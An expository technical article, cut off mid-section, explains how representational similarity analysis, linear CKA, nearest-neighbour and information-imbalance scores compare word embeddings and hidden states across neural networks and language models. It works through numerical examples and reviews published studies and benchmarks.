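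Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two networks with different numbers of dimensions can still represent things alike if the distances between their points follow the same pattern. They proposed measuring the distance between every pair of points in each network and correlating the two lists, and developed the argument further in a 2000 paper. Their method is essentially representational similarity analysis (RSA) with distances in place of cosines. One advantage of distances is that, unlike cosines, they stay the same when the same vector is added to every point.

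Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four numerical formats, which they compared to species with different sense organs. Networks with the same format but different random starts had correlations above 0.87. For three of the four formats, correlations between networks with different formats were also above 0.8. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the distances between the inputs already correlated at nearly 1 for two of these formats, and at about 0.6 between each of those and the third.

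Their second experiment deals better with this objection. It used networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, the internal units between input and output, so the spaces had different numbers of dimensions. For one input format, the correlation averaged 0.934 between networks but only 0.232 between the networks and their inputs, so the networks had clearly not just copied the pattern of their inputs. But they had all learned the same five labels, and any two networks that cluster each colour tightly will have small distances within colours and large ones between them. That alone can produce a high correlation, though it doesn't always. Networks trained on two different formats in this experiment correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell put down to shorter training.

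Neuroscientists had a similar problem, since nobody knows which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, or to which unit of a computer model. Kriegeskorte and colleagues named RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) and used it to compare brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects with a range of computer models. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (2009), Kriegeskorte compares brains to hands. The patterns of individual neurons are unique to each brain, like fingerprints, but corresponding regions serve the same function, like fingers. In one application, humans and monkeys looked at the same pictures, and the dissimilarities between responses to those pictures in a region involved in recognising objects correlated between the species, even though the human data came from brain scans and the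 monkey data from single-cell recordings.

Neuroscientists usually work with dissimilarities, often 1 minus the correlation between two patterns of activity. Subtracting each cosine from 1 wouldn't change the final score, because it reverses both lists, but replacing cosines with correlations does, because a correlation first subtracts the average of each pattern's own entries. As with LayerNorm, the result then depends on the choice of axes, so cosines are better for models that may differ by a rotation.

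RSA has the advantage of requiring no fitting. *Representational geometry* points out that comparing two systems directly would require a mapping between their units, and that estimating this mapping generally takes a separate set of data. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues recommend RSA for language models partly for this reason in *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations*. The usual alternative is to train a classifier on the hidden states, which takes many examples and can overfit by learning accidental features of those examples.

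RSA can't detect differences in the information it discards. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2025) note in *Framed RSA* that the method ignores how strongly a brain region responds on average to each stimulus, and they propose a version that takes this into account.

### BERT, GPT-2 and a language with 130 words

The Palindrome, a newsletter about mathematics and machine learning, demonstrated RSA on the token embeddings of BERT-large and GPT-2-medium. According to daily.dev, a site that summarises articles for programmers, the demonstration first correlates the two models' vectors directly and gets results near zero. It then computes the cosines between pairs of words within each model and correlates them across the models, which reveals shared semantic structure. The demonstration also covers models whose embeddings have different widths.

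The direct correlation is possible only because both models have a width of 1,024. We would expect its near-zero result whatever the models had learned. The second result is more informative because the models learned different tasks. BERT fills in missing words from the context on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words before it. Both models have tied embeddings, so the comparison doesn't mix input vectors with output vectors.

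Huang and Wu (2026), in *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona*, compared models that differ much more. Toki Pona is an invented language with about 130 words. Huang and Wu trained word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, on 1.4 million sentences from an online Toki Pona community. These vectors had 24 numbers each, while the English comparison vectors had 300 and came from news articles.

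Huang and Wu grouped the words into 27 categories, such as animals and colours, and matched each Toki Pona category with its English translation. The similarity matrices of the two languages looked much alike. In both, for example, body parts were relatively close to spatial terms, and animals were close to plants and food. But Huang and Wu compared the matrices by eye and did not calculate a correlation, so it is hard to know how strong the match is. Laakso and Cottrell had rejected tree diagrams of networks because they too allow only a visual comparison. The result also depends partly on how the researcher translates words that have no single English counterpart, such as the Toki Pona word "nena", which can mean a bump or a nose.

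### Words that are not single tokens

Even two English models may not use the same tokens. BERT marks word pieces that continue a word, so its plain "dog" token is the whole word. GPT-2 attaches the preceding space to a token, so its "dog" token without a space mostly occurs at the start of a text or inside a longer word. BERT's "dog" therefore corresponds to GPT-2's "dog" with a space in front. Matching tokens by exact spelling would pair the wrong ones and probably lower the score.

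Many words have no token of their own in one or both models. The simplest solution is to leave them out, but this limits the comparison to fairly common words, and the result may not hold for rarer ones.

Another solution is to average the vectors of a word's pieces, but this can make two words similar just because they share a piece. Suppose both models split "jellyfish" into "jelly" and "fish", and "jellybean" into "jelly" and "bean". If the three pieces have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the averages for the two words have a cosine of 0.5. This happens in both models, so it raises the RSA score even if they represent the meaning of "jellyfish" differently.

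A third option is to run the whole word through the model and use a hidden state. In a left-to-right model, this should be the hidden state at the word's last piece, because the hidden states at earlier pieces are computed without the later ones. This is a reasonable way to include rare words, but hidden states depend on context, so comparing them is different from comparing embeddings. The researcher has to choose a sentence to put the word in, or average over many sentences, and do the same for both models.

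### The choice of words

Two models can get a high score just because both separate a few obvious categories, even if their similarities are otherwise unrelated. Of the 780 pairs of words for 20 animals and 20 vehicles, 380 are within a category and 400 are between categories. Suppose that in both models the cosines average 0.6 within categories and 0.2 between them, and vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that this variation is unrelated in the two models, so whether "cat" is closer to "dog" or "horse" in one doesn't help predict which is closer in the other. The difference between the two averages contributes a variance of (380/780) × (400/780) × 0.4² = 0.04, and the unrelated variation contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The expected correlation is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8.

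The RSA score of 0.8 in this example is high only because both models separate animals from vehicles. Recalculating the score within each category would reveal this, since it would be around 0 for both the animals and the vehicles. Using a large random sample of words also helps, because it is less likely than a hand-picked list to fall into two or three neat groups.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that the choice of items can raise or lower the score. They built two artificial systems that process the same items differently. One system's similarities depend on the straight-line distance between items in a space of input features, and the other's depend on the angle between them. The two systems' similarity matrices correlated strongly for a set of birds and bicycles but weakly for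 a set of dogs and aeroplanes.

This happens because distance and angle go together for some arrangements of points but not for others. If two groups lie in different directions from the origin at about the same distance, they are far apart by both measures. If they lie in the same direction but at different distances, the straight-line distance separates them and the angle doesn't. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the chosen items a modulation effect. They found similar problems with recordings from human and monkey brains.

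This criticism is strongest against the claim that two systems work in the same way. The RSA score correctly measures the similar geometry of the birds and bicycles in the two artificial systems, but it can't show that the systems use the same features of the input or would agree about other items. For word embeddings, a high score on one list of nouns is evidence about those nouns, and further lists are needed to show that the agreement is general.

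Word frequency can act like a hidden category, because rare tokens get fewer updates during training than common ones and their vectors can end up in a different part of the space. If the word set mixes common and rare words, the two models may agree partly because both separate the words by frequency. Researchers can address this by choosing words of similar frequency. They can also make a third list, with the difference in frequency for each pair of words, and calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part of the agreement that this list can account for. Suppose the two models' lists correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at −0.5 with the frequency list. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47, so some of the agreement came from frequency but most of it did not. This method works only for influences the researcher has thought of, and Dujmović and colleagues warn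 that such corrections may be insufficient when the items differ in many unknown ways.

The number of pairs can also make a result look more certain than it is. Comparing 40 words gives 780 cosines, but these are far from independent because each word appears in 39 pairs, and a significance test has to allow for this.

### Dominant coordinates

Cosine similarity can depend mostly on a few coordinates if their values are much larger than the rest. This happens in the hidden states of large transformers, where a few coordinates can be up to 20 times larger than the others. Suppose a vector of width 1,280 has one entry of 20 and its other entries are all about 1 in size. The large entry contributes about 400 of the vector's squared length of 1,679. Two words that share this entry will have a cosine of about 0.24 even if they have nothing else in common, and with three such entries the cosine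 rises to 0.48. The vectors then all point in roughly similar directions and occupy only a small cone of the space, which is how the blogger kosti defines anisotropy.

If the large coordinate is the same for every word, it may affect RSA only slightly, as in the earlier example where every word in model A got an extra coordinate of 1. A large coordinate that varies between words for reasons unrelated to meaning causes more trouble. If "cat" and "car" in model A get a third coordinate of 5, and "dog" and "truck" get a third coordinate of 1, "cat" and "car" become the most similar pair, with a cosine of 0.96, and the RSA score with the original model falls to 0.43. Such coordinates can also raise the score. If two models each have a dominant coordinate that follows word frequency, their similarity matrices may agree mainly because of it.

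One remedy is centering, which subtracts the average vector from every word's vector before calculating the cosines. This removes whatever the vectors have in common. Rotating all the vectors still leaves the cosines unchanged, because the average rotates with them. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA with a centering step is equivalent to centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common score.

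Centering changes what the cosines mean, especially for short lists. The average of the four words in the original model A is (0.3, 0.6). Subtracting it moves "dog" to (0.5, 0) and "car" to (−0.3, 0.4), so their cosine changes from 0.6 to −0.6. The two vectors point in similar directions from the origin but lie on different sides of the average. Adding more words to the list would move the average and change this cosine again. An average over the whole vocabulary is more stable because it doesn't depend on the list.

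A coordinate that varies widely between words can still dominate after centering. In the example with values of 5 and 1, centering leaves 2 and −2, which are still larger in magnitude than any value in the other two coordinates. Standardising also divides each centered coordinate by its standard deviation across the words, so that all coordinates have the same spread.

Unlike centering, standardising depends on the orientation of the model. In the original model A, the cosine of "dog" and "car" is −0.40 after standardising. If we first rotate the model by 45 degrees, it is −0.13. Two models that are exact rotations of each other can therefore get an RSA score below 1 once both are standardised. The method can still help with real language models, because their dominant coordinates tend to lie along the models' own axes, where standardising can reduce them. But it also magnifies coordinates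 that hardly vary between words, which may contain mostly noise. It is safest to report the score both with and without standardising, since a large gap between the two means that a few coordinates strongly influence the result.

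## Other scores for the match between two similarity structures

RSA on cosines gives every pair of words the same weight and ignores the lengths of the vectors. Other scores take lengths into account, use only each word's nearest neighbours, or compare the order of the neighbours. Two models can therefore match perfectly on one score and poorly on another.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks. Its linear version compares tables of dot products. Write the n word vectors of each model as the rows of a matrix, X for one model and Y for the other, and subtract the average row from every row. Then

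CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two tables of dot products between words, and ‖XᵀX‖ equals ‖XXᵀ‖. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables, with each table written out as one long list. It runs from 0 to 1, and can't be negative because the numerator is a square. Unlike RSA, it includes the diagonal, which contains each word's squared distance from the average.

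Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change XXᵀ, so it doesn't change CKA. Multiplying all of a model's vectors by the same number a multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of CKA by a², so the score stays the same. Uneven stretching does change the score. For example, doubling the second coordinate of every word in the four-word model A gives a CKA of 0.94 with the original, compared with 0.87 for RSA.

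CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the words vary most. To see this, split each model's centered vectors into perpendicular directions, starting with the one of greatest variation. Let λᵢ be the sum of the words' squared positions along direction i in the first model, and let uᵢ be the list of those positions, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities in the second model. Kornblith and colleagues show that

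CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Suppose each model has one direction with a λ of 100 and 100 directions with a λ of 1. The words have the same positions along the large direction in both models, but the small directions are unrelated. Half of each model's variation has no counterpart in the other, yet CKA is 100² / (100² + 100 × 1²) = 0.99.

Kornblith and colleagues consider this weighting an advantage, because networks with different random starts develop similar large directions, and the distances between items depend mainly on those. But small directions can matter too. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study in which removing small directions hardly changed CKA, even when classifiers trained on the remaining directions became significantly less accurate.

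### Why not ignore stretching altogether?

The next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear transformation, not just a rotation, so some researchers have preferred scores that no such transformation can change. One example is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which gives every direction equal weight. In the example above, only one of the 101 directions matches, so the average squared correlation in CCA is about 0.01.

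Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a model has at least as many dimensions as there are items, a score that stays the same under every invertible matrix can't distinguish a perfect match from a random shuffle. Take 40 words in two models of width 1,024. If no word's vector is an exact weighted sum of the others in either model, then for any pairing of the words, some invertible matrix carries the first model's vectors onto the second's. One matrix carries each word to its counterpart, and another carries "dog" to the place of "truck" and "cat" to the place of "car". The score must therefore be the same for every pairing. Centering doesn't help, because it only makes the vectors add up to zero in both models.

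Comparing a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens avoids this problem, but comparing a list of 1,000 words in models of width 4,096 doesn't. With a list only slightly longer than the width, unrelated vectors could probably still be matched fairly closely.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the scores on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from a different random start. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with the versions of CCA. Linear CKA's advantage was much less clear for transformers, where all the scores performed reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best.

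### How far a few words can move CKA

Davari and colleagues proved that a single item can almost determine the CKA score. Compare a model with a copy of itself in which one word has moved, and let the distance of the move grow without limit. CKA falls from 1 towards

(1 / (n − 1)) × (|x|² / average |x|²) × √D

Here x is the word's original centered vector, the average is over all n words, and D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². With 1,000 words, a moved word of typical length and D = 100, the limit is 10/999, or about 0.01, even though the other 999 words haven't moved.

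RSA on uncentered cosines is much less sensitive to a single word, because the moved word is in only 999 of the 499,500 pairs and its cosines still lie between −1 and 1. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing CKA is a simple precaution, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) take in *From Plato to Aristotle*. No word can then lie far from the rest, though the scaling also discards any information in the lengths.

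Moving a whole group of points has a similar effect. Davari and colleagues generated two clusters of 10,000 points each and moved one further away. CKA between the original and altered sets soon fell below 0.2, although the arrangement within each cluster did not change.

They also showed that CKA scores can change greatly with little effect on a network's behaviour. They took an image classifier with an accuracy of 85.9% and trained it further to bring the CKA scores between its layers to chosen values while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.4% both when they made the first and last layers as similar as possible and when they made all the layers as dissimilar as possible. They also arranged the grid of scores into pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. In one altered network, the main visible change was that some images of a single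 class had moved away from all the others, much as the theorem would suggest.

The experiment proves that networks with nearly the same behaviour can have very different CKA scores, but not that CKA is misleading for networks that nobody has altered on purpose. Davari and colleagues write that many applications may never involve such changes. The experiment also compares layers within one image classifier, not two language models. Part of the problem affects RSA too, since stretching a layer and undoing the stretch in the next one changes RSA scores but not outputs. CKA's sensitivity to outliers is the more serious concern because it also arises in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study that traced high CKA scores between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs.

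### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores most pairs of words. For each word i, find its k nearest neighbours in each model, and call these sets N_A(i) and N_B(i). The word's score is the share of neighbours that the models have in common:

m(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The overall score is the average of m(i) over all words. It is 1 if every word has the same k neighbours in both models and 0 if no word has any of the same neighbours in both. The score depends on k, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it inevitably approaches 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set.

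In the following example, each model has only one number per word, and nearness means a small difference between the numbers.

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog | dog |
| dog | 4 | 1 | cat | cat |
| car | 9 | 6 | truck | truck |
| truck | 10 | 10 | car | car |

With k = 1, every word scores 1, so the overall score is 1, even though the distances differ between the models. "Cat" and "dog" are four times as far apart as "car" and "truck" in model A, and the reverse is true in model B. The correlation between the two lists of six distances is only 0.67, and linear CKA is 0.87.

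The two models in this example share more than nearest neighbours, since each word has all the others in the same order of distance in both. The order of all six distances differs, because the closest pair is "car" and "truck" in A but "cat" and "dog" in B. Shi and colleagues arrange these kinds of agreement by strength. If two models have the same distances, all pairs are in the same order of distance. If all pairs are in the same order, so are each word's neighbours, and if the neighbours are in the same order, each word has, for example, the same ten nearest neighbours. None of these implications holds in reverse. For instance, the same ten neighbours can come in a different order, so a high neighbour score can occur with a low CKA.

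You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, propose a version that also takes distances into account. They divide each model's distances by their 90th percentile, then give each shared neighbour the weight

exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its distances in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. In the example, the nearest-neighbour distances all differ by a factor of 4. With τ = 1, each weight is 1/4 and the score drops from 1 to 0.25. When You and colleagues applied this to pairs of vision and language models, agreement weakened considerably as the test became stricter. Those models agreed more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

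Ignoring distant pairs is reasonable if only close relations matter. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which claims that capable models are converging, uses the neighbour score for this reason. It argues that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. This reason is sensible, but the paper also reports that early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend towards convergence, so the results may have influenced the choice of score.

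### Finding the words that differ

The neighbour score is an average of separate scores for each word. Those scores make it easy to see whether two models differ slightly on all words or greatly on a few, which an overall score doesn't show.

Suppose one model learned mostly from books about nature and another mostly from computer code, and we compare them on seven words: "cobra", "viper", "lizard", "Java", "Ruby", "Perl" and "python". With k = 2, the neighbours of "cobra", "viper" and "lizard" are each other in both models, and so are those of "Java", "Ruby" and "Perl". But the neighbours of "python" are "cobra" and "viper" in the first model and "Ruby" and "Perl" in the second. Six words score 1 and "python" scores 0, for an average of 0.86. The models disagree completely about one word and agree about the rest, but the average alone would suggest a mild general mismatch.

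A word can score low even when the models represent it similarly. If it has many neighbours at almost the same distance, tiny differences decide which of them are among the nearest k. For example, "Tuesday" could have the other six days of the week as its nearest neighbours in both models, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.82. The models might share no neighbours with k = 2 but would share all six with k = 6. Trying several values of k and reading the neighbour lists for the lowest-scoring words can help identify such cases. Another check is to compute the word's cosine with every other word in each model and correlate the two sets of values, which is RSA for a single row of the similarity matrix.

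### Ranks and local weights

The neighbour score treats a lost neighbour the same whether it has dropped to position k + 1 or to the bottom of the list. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced the Information Imbalance, which accounts for the size of the drop. It uses the rank in model B of each word's nearest neighbour in model A, where rank 1 is the nearest. The Information Imbalance from A to B is the average of these ranks multiplied by 2/n. It is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in A are also nearest in B. If the models are unrelated, the average rank is about n/2 and the result is about 1.

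The result from B to A can differ from the result from A to B. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, illustrate this with y = x². Points with similar x have similar y, but points with similar y can have very different x, such as 3 and −3. Similarly, a model that distinguishes words by both meaning and formality may predict the neighbours in a model that distinguishes them only by meaning, but not the other way round. CKA, RSA and the neighbour score are the same in both directions, so they can't show this difference.

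Acevedo and colleagues compared hidden states for English sentences, averaged over tokens, and found that neighbours in the larger model, DeepSeek-V3, predicted neighbours in Llama3-8b better than the reverse. The larger model may represent distinctions that the smaller one lacks. Noise in the smaller model could also contribute, since in their artificial data a noisy copy predicted the original less well than the original predicted the copy. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* reports the average of the two directions, which gives a convenient single score but hides any asymmetry.

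Lee and colleagues used a score that retains more detail about each word's surroundings. They approximated each token embedding as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours, a method called locally linear embedding, and compared the weights between models. For example, if "dog" lies three quarters of the way from "cat" to "wolf", the weights are 0.25 for "cat" and 0.75 for "wolf". The standard method requires the weights to add up to 1, so rotating, uniformly scaling or shifting all of a model's embeddings doesn't change them.

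For most tokens, the weights in different language models had a high cosine similarity. This is stronger evidence than shared neighbours alone, since the neighbours must also contribute in similar proportions. But quite different proportions can still give a high cosine, such as 0.89 between the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75). Lee and colleagues also found tokens whose embeddings are probably still at their random initial values. It makes sense to leave these tokens out, because their neighbours don't reflect what a model has learned.

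### The ReSi benchmark

To find out which scores work best in practice, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested 24 of them on 14 network designs and seven datasets. The networks classified images, text or the nodes of graphs, such as papers in a citation network. Since nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, the benchmark uses six situations in which there is good reason to expect some pairs to be more similar than others:

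1. Networks with similar accuracy should be more similar than networks with different accuracy.
2. So should networks that make similar predictions on individual items.
3. Networks trained on correct labels should differ from networks trained on partly or fully random labels.
4. Networks that learned to rely on an artificial clue to the answer should differ from networks for which the clue was unreliable.
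5. Networks trained on different amounts of altered data should differ from each other.
6. Within a network, layers that are close together should be more similar than layers that are far apart.

Klabunde and colleagues found that no score did best in all their tests. Linear CKA ranked first overall for language, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The language models were BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models to judge the sentiment of film reviews or the logical relation between two sentences.

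The table gives their results for BERT on film reviews. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to the mutual nearest-neighbour score, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined. Tests 1, 2 and 6 use correlations and the others measure how well a score separates the groups, so 1 is the best possible result in every row.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Jaccard | Best of 24 |
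|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 2. Predictions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 3. Random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 4. Artificial clue | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5. Altered data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 6. Layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

CKA doesn't rank first on any of the six tests here, and the neighbour-based score does better on three of them. Its first place for language comes from a ranking that combines all models and datasets, so that ranking is not a reason to trust CKA on any particular question.

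Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA for language models, or distance correlation, which compares tables of distances instead of dot products. This advice may not apply to word embeddings because, apart from the layer test, the benchmark compares last-layer hidden states of whole texts in fine-tuned classifiers and evaluates the scores by differences in training and behaviour. The neighbour score measures more directly than CKA whether two models place "dog" near the same words. Reporting both takes little extra work, and a large gap between them is a reason to look for outliers, dominant directions or a few words that the models represent differently.

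## How much similarity structure language models share, and why

Two different language models are unlikely to agree on word similarities more closely than two runs of one method on the same text, so the agreement between runs is a rough ceiling for other comparisons. Most measurements of it come from older methods such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word and need little enough compute to be run many times.

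### Two runs on the same text

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours stay the same between training runs, which is the mutual nearest-neighbour score for a single word with k = 10. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the New York Times, with a different random start each time. The neighbours of "international" included "metropolitan" and "national" in every run, but "chairwoman" and "jazz" each appeared in only one. On average, two runs shared four of the ten neighbours.

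Those articles contain only about 690,000 words, but more text does not remove the problem. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (Borah, Barman and Awekar, 2021) used datasets of 41 to 49 million words. After 30 passes through the text, two runs of word2vec still shared fewer than 60% of their neighbours, as did two runs of GloVe, a method that fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. Two runs of fastText shared about 90%. But fastText builds a word's vector from the character sequences in it, so similarly spelled words such as "running" and "runner" are probably neighbours in every run.

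Scores based on nearest neighbours can make two runs look more different than they are. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec 128 times on reshuffled copies of the English Wikipedia. The cosine between "cat" and "dog" was 0.681, 0.684 and 0.678 in the first three runs. Neighbour lists changed more. Between two runs, "momentum" kept eight of its ten nearest neighbours, and "relativistic" dropped from 10th place to 16th, although its cosine with "momentum" fell only from 0.572 to 0.564. Many words lie at almost the same distance from "momentum", so tiny changes reorder them.

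Rettenmeier tested whether such crowding explains neighbour scores in general by calculating what each word's score would be if every cosine varied by the same amount between runs. Under that assumption, scores differ between words only because some words' neighbours are more closely spaced than others'. For the single nearest neighbour, the predicted scores correlated with the measured ones at about 0.97 or higher for all three methods in seven languages. A word's neighbour score is therefore a poor guide to how much its own vector has changed.

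RSA should be much less sensitive to these small changes. The cosines between "momentum" and other words varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.01. If this is typical, and the cosines of different word pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected correlation between two runs is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.01²) = 0.99. The ceiling for RSA may therefore be close to 1 even where the ceiling for shared neighbours is 0.8 or lower.

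### Different sizes of one model

Lee and colleagues applied RSA to the token embeddings of GPT-2 (four sizes), Llama 3 (five sizes) and Gemma 2 (three sizes). For each model family, they picked 20,000 tokens at random, computed the cosine between every pair of them (about 200 million pairs) in each model, and correlated these cosines between models.

Correlations among the four GPT-2 models ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. The two smaller models correlated at 0.81 and the two larger ones at 0.89, while each smaller model correlated with each larger one at about 0.7. This is substantial agreement between models of different widths, but well below the ceiling that the word2vec runs suggest.

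In Llama 3, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models (1B and 3B) have tied embeddings and the larger models have untied ones, so Lee and colleagues compared both kinds of vector.

| Llama 3 models | Correlation of embeddings | Correlation of unembeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1B and 3B (both tied) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1B (tied) and 8B (untied) | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 1B (tied) and 70B (untied) | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 8B and 11B-Vision (both untied) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
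| 8B and 70B (both untied) | 0.41 | 0.86 |

The unembeddings agree closely throughout. The embeddings of a tied and an untied model hardly agree, as expected, since a tied vector mostly resembles an unembedding. But that mismatch can't explain the last row, where the 8B and 70B models are both untied. Their embeddings correlate at only 0.41, less than half the figure for their unembeddings.

Lee and colleagues also compared each Llama 3 model with its instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, and found correlations of 0.98 or more. This shows that the extra training barely moves the token vectors, but it is not evidence that separately trained models converge, because each tuned version started from the original model's trained weights.

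Gemma 2 is the exception among the three families. The 2B and 9B models correlated at 0.70, but the 27B model correlated with them at only 0.39 and 0.36. Lee and colleagues don't explain this because they don't know enough about how Google trained the models. One possible reason is that Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger model's predictions, but trained the 27B model on text in the ordinary way.

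The high Llama 3 scores may have a similar cause. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting down an 8B model and training the result partly on the predictions of larger Llama models. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about models from different companies. Even when models in a family are trained separately, they share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and probably much of their training data.

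Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the data. GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo-7B have the same tokenizer but were trained on different datasets, and they correlated at only 0.32. The authors take this as preliminary evidence that training data matters a great deal, but the evidence is weak because the two models also differ in size and design. The paper also doesn't specify whether the figure is for embeddings or unembeddings, which are separate matrices in both models. If it is for embeddings, it is not far below the 0.41 for the 8B and 70B Llama models, so different data may have had little effect.

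### Close neighbours can agree when the overall pattern does not

In a sample of 20,000 random tokens, each token's ten nearest neighbours make up only 0.05% of its pairs. A correlation over all pairs therefore depends almost entirely on pairs of largely unrelated tokens, such as "police" and a fragment of computer code. Two models could both place "police" near "cops" and "Officers" and still have a low correlation.

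Lee and colleagues also made comparisons that use only nearby tokens. In one, they compared the weights that rebuild each token from its neighbours and found them similar for most tokens. They saw the same trend in Llama 3's embeddings, including the untied ones, as in the unembeddings.

Some tokens had weights with a cosine of 0 between models, and Lee and colleagues suspected that these tokens were still at their random starting values. Their check gives this only limited support. They found 13,967 such tokens in the 8B Llama model, about a tenth of its vocabulary, but only 924 were on an existing list of 2,225 undertrained tokens. Most of the mismatches probably have some other cause. One possibility is crowded neighbourhoods, where the two models' weights for a token can fall on entirely different neighbours.

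The other comparison uses a token's intrinsic dimension, a measure of how many directions its neighbours spread out in. Lee and colleagues took a token's nearest neighbours and counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of their variation. In GPT-2-medium, the number was 508 for "56", whose neighbours are other two-digit numbers, and 577 for "police". It was 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours have no obvious connection, and about 605 for random vectors. Tokens with lower intrinsic dimension tended to have neighbours with related meanings according to ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. The rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and relatedness was −0.67 in GPT-2-medium and −0.45 in the 3B Llama model, but the pattern was reversed in the smallest Gemma model, where the correlation was 0.22.

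For 500 random tokens, intrinsic dimensions correlated between GPT-2 models at 0.74 to 0.96. In Gemma 2, the 27B model was again the exception, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.03. For the 1B and 8B Llama models, the cosines of the embeddings correlated at 0.01 but the intrinsic dimensions correlated at 0.64, so two models can have something in common even when their RSA score is near zero. A matching intrinsic dimension means only that a token's neighbours are about equally spread out in both models, not that the neighbours are the same, so the similar weights are the stronger evidence.

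### Models from different developers

*Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compares token embeddings across three families of multilingual models: Google's mT5, Facebook's XLM-R and the open project BLOOM. The families have about 45,000 tokens in common, and for each token the study counted how many of the 100 nearest neighbours two models shared. The XLM-R models shared up to 60, while the mT5 models shared 20 to 30 on average. The BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters shared only 5 to 10 with other models, and the 3-billion version shared 15 to 20.

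Two unrelated models would share only about 0.2 neighbours out of 100 by chance (100 × 100 / 45,000). The least similar model shared five with the others, more than 20 times as many. Most of its neighbours were still different, so a word's neighbours in this model are a poor guide to its neighbours in XLM-R.

Other comparisons across developers use hidden states. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models of about 7 billion parameters the same common-sense questions and programming tasks, then compared their last-layer hidden states at the final token using four similarity scores. Some models, such as StableLM Alpha, looked unlike all the others on the common-sense questions. The paper concludes that representations "do not seem to be universal". But which models stood out depended on the score used,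 and the average rank correlation between scores was only 0.35 on the common-sense questions. Two of the scores also have no clear upper limit, which makes it hard to tell whether a group of models is uniformly similar or uniformly different.

A more recent study, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), includes a chance level and a much harder test. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues compared models that had each learned a single language. These Goldfish models share a design but have separate vocabularies and training texts. The researchers gave them sentences and their translations in nine languages and averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens, with more weight on later ones. They then computed linear CKA between every pair of models.

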